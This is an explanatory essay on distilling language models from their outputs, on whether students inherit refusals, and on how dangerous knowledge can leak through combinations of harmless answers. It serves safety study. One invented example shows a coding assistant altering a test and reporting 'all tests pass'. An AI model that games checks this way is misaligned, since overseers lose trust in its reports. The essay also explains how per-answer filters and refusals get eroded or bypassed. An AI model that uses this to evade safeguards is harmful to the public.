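# Harder-to-copy model outputs and aligned behaviour: the trade-offs

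## What can an outsider learn from a model's outputs?

Distillation is the training of one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make small, cheap models that behave like large, expensive ones. But anyone who can put questions to a model and store the replies can train on them without the owner's involvement. Several companies that sell access to large language models now try to prevent this by hiding the model's reasoning, altering its text, changing how it picks its words, or giving worse answers to accounts they suspect of copying.

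All of these measures aim to lower extractability, which is how much an outsider can learn about a model, or reproduce of it, from its outputs alone. But safety work tries to secure aligned behaviour in those same outputs, so a change that hinders copying might also make the model less truthful, less likely to refuse a dangerous request, or harder to supervise.

### How distillation works

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

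$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. The model picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and explained why the probabilities matter. An image classifier shown a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between those probabilities reflects something about how the classifier generalises, which can't be recovered from the label alone. In their test on handwritten digits, a small network (the student) made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the probabilities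 of a large network (the teacher), which itself made 67. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the probability the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. After they corrected the student's bias against 3s, it recognised 98.6% of those in the test set.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the idea over to models that write text. Let $c_j$ stand for the prompt plus the text before position $j$, $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's. Training on full output probabilities minimises

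$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_j \sum_k q(k \mid c_j)\,\log p(k \mid c_j)$$

where $k$ runs over the whole vocabulary. Training on sampled text minimises

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_j \log p(y_j \mid c_j)$$

where $y$ is a text that the teacher wrote. Suppose a teacher continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" at 0.9 and "Sydney" at 0.1. Under the first loss the student receives both numbers at once. Under the second it sees a single word, and it would have to see many replies to the same prompt before the teacher's ten per cent of doubt became visible.

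Kim and Rush note that the text loss, averaged over the teacher's samples, equals the loss against the teacher's probabilities for complete texts. An outsider who has only text can therefore train toward the same target, but needs more data and gets a noisier training signal. These disadvantages can be small. Kim and Rush trained on one translation per sentence, the best that a search procedure could find, and on English to German this worked better than matching the probabilities word by word.

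Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, worked out how fast a student can approach its teacher at three levels of access. With $|S|$ possible inputs, $|A|$ possible labels and $n$ samples, the worst-case error of the best student shrinks as follows, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

- $\sqrt{|S||A|/n}$ if the student sees only the teacher's labels;
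- $|S||A|/n$ if it also sees the probability of each label the teacher chose;
- $|S|/n$ if it sees the probabilities of all labels.

With 100 inputs and 1,000 labels, reaching an error of 0.1 would take about 10 million samples from labels alone, 1 million with the probability of each chosen label, and 1,000 with all the probabilities. These figures come from setting the constants in the rates to one; Zhao and Zhu do not give them. The proofs treat every input as a separate problem, whereas a language model applies what it learns from one prompt to others, so the order of the three cases is a better guide to language models than the sample counts are.

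### What an interface reveals

A provider chooses which outputs leave its servers, and they differ a good deal in what they are worth to a student.

| Output | What a student gets from it | What limits its value |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Finished text to imitate | It omits the steps that led there |
| Output probabilities | The teacher's doubts and second choices at every token | Teacher and student need a shared vocabulary |
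| Reasoning trace (the text a model writes before its answer) | The steps, with false starts and corrections | It is long and costly to train on, and often hidden |
| Summary of the trace | The main steps in order | Intermediate working drops out |
| Tool calls (commands to a browser, program or search engine) | A sequence of actions that completed a task | Part of the value lies in the reasoning behind the actions |
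| Grades given to other text | A judgement on the student's own attempts | Each new grade costs a query |

Probabilities are the most informative of a model's outputs, but outsiders rarely get them. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that methods that rely on them do not work for closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which return only text. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) makes the same point about closed models that act as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps.

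Showing only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens may not protect a model from being copied. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on the probabilities of a 4-billion-parameter teacher from the same open model family, Qwen3. With only the 15 most likely of 151,936 tokens at each position, plus the two tags that mark the start and end of reasoning, the student scored 0.477 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With the full vocabulary, it scored 0.474. All the students, including those trained on the full vocabulary, scored below the original 1.7-billion-parameter model, so the experiment shows that the cut made little difference but gives no evidence that distillation helps. In another model family, students trained on similarly short lists never closed their reasoning and could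 not be scored.

However, the cut increased the student's disagreement with the teacher's complete distribution. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that storing only the top probabilities gives the student a biased picture of the teacher, and they link this to worse performance and calibration in pre-training. A student may therefore match its teacher's top choices but not the teacher's confidence in them.

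The reasoning trace attracts the most attention of any text output. Companies typically hide the full trace, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), a paper on unauthorised distillation from an industry body of AI developers. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) measured how much traces help when training a student model on a teacher's outputs. The researchers collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two large teachers, had other models shorten them to between 8.6% and 21% of their length, and trained students on the full traces, the short versions or the answers alone. A 9-billion-parameter student reached an accuracy of 0.862 with full traces, 0.830 and 0.815 with the two short versions, and 0.781 with answers only. Full traces gave higher accuracy than short ones for every student and both teachers.

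By subtraction, the short versions recovered between 40% and 60% of what the 9-billion-parameter student lost when it had no trace. Commercial summaries may well teach less than that, because Griot and colleagues told their compressors to preserve the essential logical steps, and a provider can tell its own summariser to leave them out. However, *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) found no consistent advantage for detailed traces over summaries. That comparison was much smaller and covered a single training objective, so it does not outweigh the larger study, but it is a reason not to assume that detail always helps.

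Outsiders can also train a model on records of another model's tool use. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro carry out tasks on websites and kept 2,322 successful runs. Training on these runs raised a 9-billion-parameter student model's score from 31.0% to 41.5% on WebArena, a test of web tasks on which Gemini 3 Pro scores 51.2%. The student also improved from 33.3% to 51.5% on a business platform absent from its training data. When Lù and Reddy tested the parts of their method separately, they found that the written reasoning in the runs contributed measurably to the gain.

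Grades also let a student practise recovering from its own mistakes, which it can't do by imitating finished text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. With a closed teacher, the feedback has to come from the teacher's text and still apply to what the student currently writes, as *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains. One solution is to ask the teacher for a verbal score on each attempt, which *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes as effective but expensive. A cheaper solution is to train a separate critic to compare the student's text with stored teacher answers, so that the teacher doesn't have to answer again.

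### The safety behaviour in the same outputs

An alignment property is a feature of outputs that safety work aims to secure. Four of them matter most here:

- Refusal: the model declines harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon.
- Truthfulness: what the model asserts is correct, and it admits when it does not know.
- Calibration: its confidence matches its record, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.
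- Readable reasoning: a person or a program can follow from the trace how the model reached its answer. Monitorability, a closely related term, is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading the trace.

These properties are patterns across many outputs, so a student model might pick them up and a measure that alters outputs might damage them.

Suppose a coding assistant's final answer is "Fixed, all tests pass," but its trace contains the sentence "The total is wrong because the function rounds each price before adding, but changing the expected figure in the test is quicker." A user who reads that sentence knows which line to check, and an overseer sees that the assistant tampered with a test. A student model trained on it gets a correct diagnosis of the bug, which the final answer omits, but may also learn to tamper with tests. Deleting the sentence would take this information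 away from all three. If the provider instead hid traces from customers but showed them to its own overseers, the overseers would still see the tampering.

The example is invented, but Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *From Evidence to Judgment*. They trained four models to judge each retrieved document in writing, name any conflict between the documents, and then answer or refuse. The training traces came from a panel of other language models, so this was distillation. The fixed format let the researchers see at which stage an answer went wrong. Training in this format also improved the models' decisions about when to refuse. On a combined measure of missed and needless refusals, where 1 is perfect, the untrained models scored at most 0.429 and the trained ones at least 0.826. Training on answers alone did worse. However, these were refusals for lack of evidence,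 and the study did not test whether a reader could catch deliberate misconduct.

### The case for limiting copying

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes the providers' argument most plainly. It accuses three Chinese laboratories of running more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. By its account, DeepSeek had Claude grade text against set criteria and write out the reasoning behind finished answers, Moonshot tried to reconstruct reasoning traces, and MiniMax targeted coding and tool use. These targets match the more valuable rows of the table above.

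The safety argument is that distillation passes on dangerous capabilities, such as skill in cyberattacks, while copies are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards. These capabilities would spread further if the copier published the copy for anyone to download. Anthropic adds that distillation undermines American export controls on advanced chips.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and its post gives outsiders no data to check the attribution. More importantly, the post reports no test of the claim about safeguards. The claim is still plausible, because someone who asks only for code will collect few refusals, and a student model can't imitate a filter that sits outside the original model. But the post uses "safeguards" to mean both such filters and behaviour trained into Claude, and the trained behaviour does show in the outputs. Later experiments test whether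 student models learn it.

Someone who wants one narrow skill may need far less traffic than a laboratory that wants a general-purpose rival, and so may be harder to detect. Dividing Anthropic's totals gives roughly 700 exchanges per account. Lù and Reddy's training set holds 16,353 individual steps, about a thousandth of the traffic that Anthropic reported, though they used further queries for writing and judging tasks.

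Neither Anthropic nor the Frontier Model Forum objects to distillation as such. Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate method that laboratories use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The Forum's brief treats any distillation within a company or under a permissive open licence as authorised. It lists as benefits models small enough to run on a phone, lower running costs, faster replies, and versions for specialised fields such as the life sciences. In its account of unauthorised distillation, the Forum repeats the safety argument, again without testing it.

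The brief also concedes that every extraction technique it describes has benign uses. A teacher may ask a model to criticise a worked solution, and a researcher may ask it to grade another model's answers and explain the grade. A provider often cannot tell these users from a copier on the basis of a single request, so a measure that acts on outputs will affect some of them too. The brief hardly discusses people who break a provider's terms without meaning harm. Lù and Reddy give ordinary reasons for wanting a local copy of a skill: large models are expensive, and using them sends data to third parties.

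The strength of the safety case for limiting extraction depends on what students inherit from their teachers, both good and bad. How much limiting extraction harms the model's behaviour and reduces what users and overseers can see is a separate question. A particular defence could do more harm than good even if copies lose every safeguard, and a harmless defence that is easy to apply could be worth having even if copies keep most of them.

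## Does a student copy its teacher's safe behaviour?

Providers claim that copies of their models are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) repeat this claim, citing others, in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. It is true almost by definition for filters and account checks that run outside the model. But a student can learn to imitate refusals, so the claim needs evidence there.

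### How many refusals a copier collects

A student learns to refuse from its teacher only if its training data contains refusals. Suppose a copier asks for code, mathematics and summaries, and 1 prompt in 10,000 happens to draw a refusal. A million stored replies would then include 100 refusals. For comparison, *Imprinting* (2026), which finds that a teacher's willingness to accept harm passes to students even through data without harmful requests, uses 5,000 safety responses for standard safety fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples). At the assumed rate, a copier would need 50 million exchanges to collect 5,000 refusals by accident, about three times the traffic that Anthropic attributed to all three laboratories together. The copier may also delete the few refusals it collects, since they don't help the student learn to code.

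The refusal rate here is invented, and the real rate depends on the questions asked. Someone who collects answers about chemistry or computer security will get more refusals than someone who collects translations.

A student with no refusals in its distillation data may still refuse, because many students have had safety training before distillation and could keep the refusals they learned then. To find out whether a student has kept them, researchers have to compare it with the same model before distillation as well as with the teacher.

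### What harmless data do to refusals

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) reports the first of these comparisons, in three open model families (Llama, Gemma and Qwen). In each family, the teacher had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the student had 2 or 3 billion and already refused most harmful requests. The training data were about 15,000 ordinary instructions, and the loss gave equal weight to the dataset's answers and the teacher's output probabilities.

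The researchers ran each pair twice, once with every example wrapped in a chat template, the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and once without it. At test time every student received the chat template, as it would in normal use. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each student complied with in two test sets, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The last column shows students trained only on the dataset's answers, in the chat format.

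| Student and test | Before | Distilled, no chat template | Distilled, chat template | No teacher, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |

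The students became more compliant with harmful requests in almost every case, although the training data were harmless. Compliance was higher with the chat template in every comparison. On two further test sets, compliance rates stayed at 11% or below, so the size of the increase varied considerably with the test.

The last column matters most for the providers' argument. In three of the six rows, the student without a teacher became slightly more compliant than the distilled one. In those rows, the further training itself seems to have reduced refusals. The clearest exception is Llama on HarmBench, where the teacher's probabilities made the drop in refusals much larger.

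The reason the format matters is less certain. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that training on harmless conversations overwrites a link between the chat markers and the habit of refusing. To look for this link inside the models, they subtracted the average internal activity on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. The difference is a direction along which the model separates the two kinds of prompt. After distillation in the chat format, Gemma's new direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 with the old one (1 would mean no change), and the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along it fell from 369 to 176. After distillation without the chat format, the similarity was 0.99 and the gap was 356.

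Llama fits this account less well. Without the template, its refusal direction hardly moved, with a similarity of 0.97, and the gap between harmful and harmless prompts grew slightly. Yet its compliance rate on HarmBench requests more than doubled. A model can evidently keep its internal distinction between the two kinds of prompt and still refuse less.

The researchers also gave teacher and student different formats. They conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but in their results the match between the two formats seems to matter more. Llama's rate on HarmBench was 39.8% when both used the chat template and 29.8% when neither did, but only 13.4% when only the student used it and 11.4% when only the teacher did. A mismatch may make the teacher's probabilities less useful, in which case the student would keep its refusals because it learned less.

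The researchers suggest training without the template and deploying with it, which protects users who reach the student through a normal chat interface. But when they removed the template at test time, the students trained without it complied with 51%, 41% and 58% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 35%, 20% and 45% before distillation. Anyone who downloads a published copy of the student can choose the format, so the protection would do little to stop someone who wants harmful answers.

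Jahan and Sun (2025) came closer to an outsider's position in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, because their student saw only text. They sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 25,000 of the replies. They reported a cost of about $12. On 50 harmful medical prompts, a classifier marked 43 of the student's answers as unsafe, compared with 33 of the teacher's and 23 from the same Llama model before this training. On 5,000 machine-written prompts, the unsafe rates were 65%, 49% and 48%, respectively.

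Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill transfers while safety collapses, but their data support only part of this. On one safety measure, 66% of the replies from the teacher, Meditron, were unsafe, so it had little safe behaviour to pass on. This result is also hard to reconcile with their other safety measure, on which Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the prompts. At least half the prompts must have drawn a reply that counted both as declining to answer and as unsafe.

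There is also little evidence that skill transferred. Similarity between Llama's answers and Meditron's fell from 0.495 to 0.416 after training on BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, and rose slightly on another measure, from 0.320 to 0.348. Training on harmless medical answers still made Llama comply with more harmful requests, which agrees with the table above.

The evidence on distilling reasoning is more mixed. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports a systematic decline in safety among models that acquired reasoning through simple distillation, including those distilled from DeepSeek-R1. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models. On benign prompts, the distilled models gave toxic replies 20.3% of the time and the ordinary models 17.7%. Stereotyped replies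 were also more common in the distilled models, at 10.5% compared with 4.9%. But the distilled models leaked much less private information, 49.7% compared with 96.5% in one attack condition, and refused more often in the privacy tests. One kind of safe behaviour can therefore improve while another gets worse, which a study that measures only refusals of dangerous requests will miss.

### When the data do contain refusals

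Adding the teacher's refusals to the training data can make a student less safe, so a lack of refusals is not the whole problem. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), the teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which complied with 3.1% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). Training students on its refusals raised the rate at which jailbreaks worked on them by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing the "boundary" refusals, those in less clear-cut cases, reduced or reversed the increase.

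The paper offers three hypotheses. Small flaws in the teacher may grow in the student; the new training may erase some of the student's earlier safety training; and the text of a refusal leaves out the policy or reasoning behind it. The third would explain why borderline cases did the harm. If the teacher declines one question about medicines and answers a very similar one, the student is trained on both replies but isn't given a rule for telling the questions apart.

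A natural remedy is to train the student on the teacher's reasoning as well. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examined students that learned from a teacher's reasoning about safety and found that a safety gap between teacher and student remained. A larger or more capable teacher did not reliably narrow the gap, and some produced less safe students. Students of smaller teachers lost more of their general ability.

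The teacher's skill at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones may matter more than its size. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a mathematical model borrowed from statistical physics, in which the student either answers or refuses and the teacher influences which it does. In the model, a teacher that recognises hazards well lets the student become both more reliable on ordinary questions and safer on risky ones, while one that recognises them poorly limits how far the student can achieve both. The result depends on the physical analogy and does not show how large the effect is in any particular language model.

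*DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that even a teacher explicitly told to avoid harm can make a student's text more harmful. The students had to judge whether a question about demographic groups calls for recognising a real difference between them. One question was whether a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. The original model answered no and gave a harmless reason. After training on a teacher's explanations, it correctly answered yes but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding.

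Pan and colleagues then compared each of the student's explanations with the one it gave before distillation. Where a toxicity classifier and a second language model agreed that the new one was worse, they asked the same teacher for a safer version and trained the student on it. This reduced the number of such cases by 72.6%, while the full procedure raised an 8-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%. The reduction may be overstated, because the paper describes running the audit on test prompts and then adding the flagged cases to the repair data. The study also concerns harmful explanations, so it can't show whether students stop refusing dangerous requests. But the same teacher wrote both the explanations that made the student worse and those that repaired it. The improvement came from checking the student's output and choosing new examples accordingly, which an ordinary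 copier has no reason to do.

### Safety distilled on purpose

Trainers who set out to transfer safety have had more success. A model that learns to refuse after its main training, or pretraining, often stops refusing when someone later fine-tunes it, even on harmless data. Models keep safe behaviour better when their developers build it into pretraining. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a student can acquire this durability by distillation.

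Shang and colleagues used SafeLM-1.7B, a small model with safety built into its pretraining, as the teacher and an ordinary model of the same size as the student. Every version of the student also trained on conventional safety data. They then fine-tuned each version on school mathematics problems and measured how often it complied with harmful requests before and after, averaged over four test sets.

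| Training of the student | Before maths training (%) | After maths training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data, no teacher | 2.6 | 14.2 |
| Safety data and an ordinary safety-trained teacher, on-policy | 1.8 | 15.8 |
| Safety data and SafeLM, on text written by SafeLM | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| Safety data and SafeLM, on-policy | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| SafeLM itself, with the same safety data | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Before the mathematics training all the students look safe, and a test at that point would have missed the difference between them. Only the combination of SafeLM and on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's own text, gave much protection afterwards. With $p$ for the student's probabilities and $q$ for the teacher's, as in the earlier losses, the on-policy loss is

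$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\sum_j \sum_k p(k \mid c_j)\,\log\frac{p(k \mid c_j)}{q(k \mid c_j)}\right]$$

where $y$ is the student's own text. In practice Shang and colleagues summed only over the student's most probable tokens. The loss is large wherever the student gives a high probability to a token that has a low one under the teacher.

Suppose a student begins its answer to a request for a poison with "First, you will need". A teacher that refuses such requests never writes this opening, so its text contains no example of how to turn back from it. On-policy training uses the teacher's probabilities at this point, so the student learns to move away from a harmful answer it has already begun. Shang and colleagues found that on-policy training cut the probability of harmful words far more than training on the teacher's text did.

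The student averaged 48.2% on four tests of general ability, against 27.4% for SafeLM, so it did not have to take on its teacher's weaknesses. The safety benefit was smaller in students from another model family. After the mathematics training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student complied with 11.6% of harmful requests, against 18.7% for one trained without the teacher. The benefit disappeared when a fifth or more of the later training data were harmful examples. Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pretrained teacher to test, so it isn't clear how much of the result is specific to SafeLM.

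After later fine-tuning, a vision-language student trained with the method complied with 8.8% of harmful requests, while one with ordinary safety training complied with 33.3%. In another experiment, the teacher was a model whose developers had removed hazardous biology from its pretraining data. Its student scored 31.3% on a test of that knowledge and 32.0% after later training. A student that had this knowledge removed by a common unlearning method started lower, at 28.1%, but rose to 36.3% after later training.

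Other projects show that a trainer can choose which parts of a teacher's behaviour the student takes over. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher steered so strongly towards refusal that it declined nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students did not pick up this habit. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes a method for repairing a model that fine-tuning has made harmful. The original safe model teaches the student on harmful prompts, and a model with the newly acquired skill teaches it on ordinary tasks. The student therefore need not inherit the safe model's excessive refusals or the other teacher's failure to refuse harmful requests.

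Deliberate distillation can also teach safe behaviour other than refusal. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) deals with small agents that break a policy after seeing an earlier case that was decided correctly. After distillation, the agents acted safely in nearly all runs on new cases, without refusing the task. The researchers also tested some models on kinds of case left out of their training, and one of these models did not improve on them.

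An outsider would struggle to reproduce the best of these results. Shang and colleagues' form of on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and closed models do not supply them. Someone who can only collect a teacher's replies is closer to the third row of the table, where safety looked excellent at first and then fell to the level of a student with no teacher. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a capable copier would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Shang and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, but if it reduces refusals as their mathematics training did, the refusals a student learned from its teacher's text might not last.

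A copier who wants a safe model does not need the original's refusals. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) write in *ThinkSafe* that distillation from an outside teacher can restore a reasoning model's safety but may harm its reasoning. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes this harm to demonstrations that do not come from the student's own outputs. Lee and colleagues therefore had the student write its own safety examples by steering it towards refusal, then trained it on the examples that passed a safety filter. This substantially improved safety in students from two model families and kept their reasoning competitive.

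### How far the providers' claim holds

The claim is sound for filters and account checks. It is plausible for refusals if the copier collects only answers to ordinary tasks and adds no safety training. But refusals would often weaken without any teacher, as Budathoki and colleagues' comparison shows. Someone who fine-tunes a freely available model on their own harmless data may weaken its refusals just as much, and limits on distillation would not prevent that. The added danger from distillation is any new capability the student gains from the copied answers.

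The importance of inherited refusals therefore depends largely on what the copier wants. A company that intends to sell its model to the public has a commercial reason to make it refuse harmful requests, and can add its own safety training. Someone who wants a model without restrictions gains little from inherited refusals and can train them away. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, the student with more durable safety was no safer than the ordinary one once a fifth of the later training data was harmful. Inherited refusals would make the most difference for a copier who means no harm but doesn't think about safety, such as a small firm that wants a cheap coding model.

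None of these experiments measures what happens when a large laboratory trains on millions of exchanges and then applies its own safety training. Budathoki and colleagues, like Jahan and Sun, used students of 2 to 8 billion parameters and trained only a small set of added weights. Their results make Anthropic's claim credible for cheap copies of that kind. To show that the claim also holds for the laboratories it accuses, Anthropic would have to test their models' refusals and separate the effect of distillation from the effects of the rest of their training.

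Jahan and Sun propose several defences, including randomising or diversifying refusals so that a student cannot generalise from them. If this worked, copies would be less likely to refuse but could still learn dangerous capabilities from the teacher's other outputs. Jahan and Sun also suggest the reverse, distillation that trains the student to reproduce refusals along with useful answers, but this needs the cooperation of whoever trains the student.

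## Can outputs that are each safe still pass on dangerous capability?

A model refuses individual requests, and an output filter, a program that checks answers before they leave the provider's servers, usually judges one answer at a time. Both can miss a danger that lies in a combination of answers. Someone could therefore gain a dangerous capability by collecting answers that are each harmless, without being refused.

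Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that dangerous knowledge can leak from a language model in the same way that identities leaked from published personal data. Publishers used to delete names from a data set to hide who was in it, but some combinations of ordinary attributes belonged to only one person, so anyone with a little background information could still identify that person. The paper offers a theory of how much dangerous knowledge leaks and what is lost by stopping it.

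### What a check on single answers misses

The theory separates two kinds of adversary. A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden text, such as working malware. The attempt either succeeds or fails, and the provider can tell which by reading the answer. An inferential adversary wants to become more confident of the answer to a dangerous question, and can reason towards it from answers that the provider is willing to give. The provider cannot detect this by reading those answers one by one.

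Let $q$ be the dangerous question, $a^*$ its correct answer and $h$ the record of the adversary's exchanges with the model. The adversary gives the correct answer a probability of $p(a^* \mid q)$ before the exchanges and $p(a^* \mid h, q)$ after them. Glukhov and colleagues define impermissible information leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = p(a^* \mid h, q)\,\log\frac{p(a^* \mid h, q)}{p(a^* \mid q)}$$

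The logarithm measures the factor by which the adversary's belief has grown. Used alone, it would score a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% the same as a rise from 10% to 90%, although only the second leaves the adversary nearly sure. Multiplying by the final belief makes the second rise count a hundred times as much. If a question has several forbidden answers, the measure adds up the leakage for each. It does not include growing belief in any other answer.

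Suppose a security researcher announces that one of five widely used software packages has a serious flaw but does not say which. The flaw can occur only in a package that opens compressed files and contains C code. An attacker initially thinks each package has a 20% chance of being the flawed one. The attacker asks a language model which of the five open compressed files, then asks which contain C code. The model truthfully names three packages in each answer, and two packages appear in both. For simplicity, assume the attacker has no other way to get this information.

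| Answers received | Packages still possible | Belief in the flawed package | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20% | 0 |
| Compressed files only | 3 | 33% | 0.17 |
| C code only | 3 | 33% | 0.17 |
| Both | 2 | 50% | 0.46 |

The leakage figures use natural logarithms. Neither answer mentions the flaw, but each doubles the odds that the attacker gives to the flawed package, from 1:4 to 1:2 and then to 1:1. A filter that allowed each answer to leak up to 0.2 would pass both, even though together they leak more than twice that limit.

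To keep the attacker from reaching 50%, the provider has to withhold one of the answers. If both questions come from the same account, it could answer one and refuse the other. If they come from two accounts, the provider can't tell that they belong together, so it would have to withhold one of the answers from everyone.

An administrator who runs all five packages may ask the same questions to decide which to switch off until a fix arrives. If one answer is missing, the administrator is left with three packages that might need the fix instead of two. A programmer who wants to know, for an unrelated reason, which packages contain C code may get no answer.

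### Setting a limit on leakage

Glukhov and colleagues use the term "censorship mechanism" for any rule that changes the model's answers to meet a safety condition. An $\epsilon$-censorship mechanism keeps the expected leakage from one exchange at or below a limit, $\epsilon$, for every question an adversary might ask and every starting belief that the provider considers possible.

One such mechanism adapts a survey technique for protecting people's privacy, called randomised response. The mechanism returns the model's answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns a safe reply, such as an empty one. To meet the limit, the provider sets

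$$t = \min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{I_{\max}},\,1\right)$$

where $I_{\max}$ is the largest expected leakage that any single question could cause without the mechanism. If the most revealing question leaks ten times the limit, the model answers one question in ten.

The proof assumes that an adversary learns nothing from the safe reply. This is reasonable if the mechanism withholds answers at random and at the same rate for every question it covers. A model that withheld answers mainly on dangerous questions would break the assumption, because the adversary could infer which questions matter from the ones it didn't answer.

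Suppose the provider in the example wants both questions together to leak no more than 0.17 on average, which is what one answer leaks. If it decides separately and at random whether to answer each question, the expected leakage is

$$0.46\,t^2 + 2 \times 0.17\,t(1-t)$$

The first term covers the case where the attacker gets both answers, and the second covers the case where the attacker gets only one. Setting the sum equal to 0.17 gives a $t$ of about 0.43, so the provider would withhold each answer 57% of the time. The attacker would still receive both answers in about 19% of cases and reach a belief of 50%. The mechanism limits average leakage, so some attackers will learn more than the average.

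An attacker can also ask repeatedly, so the provider has to choose $\epsilon$ with the number of exchanges in mind. For $k$ exchanges in separate conversations, Glukhov and colleagues bound total leakage at $k\epsilon$ plus a term for dependence between the answers. They suggest that this extra term could vanish if there is a single truth and every answer follows from it. But the simple sum needs some care, because both answers in the example follow from fixed facts about the packages and together still leak more than twice as much as one answer, at least when leakage is measured on the answers actually given.

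### What honest users lose

Two theorems describe the loss of usefulness. Theorem 5.6 covers randomised response alone and assumes that a safe reply is worthless to an honest user. The expected usefulness of an exchange then falls to a fraction $t$ of its original value. In the example, the administrator and the programmer would each get an average of 43% of that value from a question. An administrator who needs both answers would get both only 19% of the time.

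Because $t$ depends on the most revealing question, everyone whose questions the mechanism covers bears this loss, including people whose own questions reveal very little. A provider could reduce the damage by applying the mechanism only to sensitive subjects, but it would first have to recognise them, and questions about file formats and programming languages would be hard to identify as sensitive.

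Theorem 5.7 applies to every $\epsilon$-censorship mechanism, including ones that rewrite answers. It assumes that honest users also come to learn something, and it measures usefulness by how much information a reply gives them about their own question. In simplified notation, the bound is

$$U \le \epsilon + \inf_{q,\,p}\left[H(\text{user's question} \mid q) + I_{\text{permitted}}(q)\right]$$

Here $U$ is what the honest user learns. $H$ is the uncertainty that would remain about the user's question if one knew the answer to the dangerous question $q$. $I_{\text{permitted}}$ is the information the reply gives in favour of permitted answers to $q$. The bound is the lowest value over all dangerous questions and adversary beliefs $p$, so the dangerous question closest to the user's own sets the limit.

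The administrator and the attacker have the same question, so $H$ is zero, and any limit on what the attacker can learn about which package is flawed limits the administrator equally. For someone who wants to know how to install one of the packages, $H$ is large, because knowing which package has the flaw would not answer that question. The theorem therefore places almost no restriction on what this user can learn. The unavoidable loss falls mainly on people whose work is close to the danger, such as security staff. Other users may still lose a good deal if the provider uses a crude mechanism, because the theorem gives only the most a user could learn.

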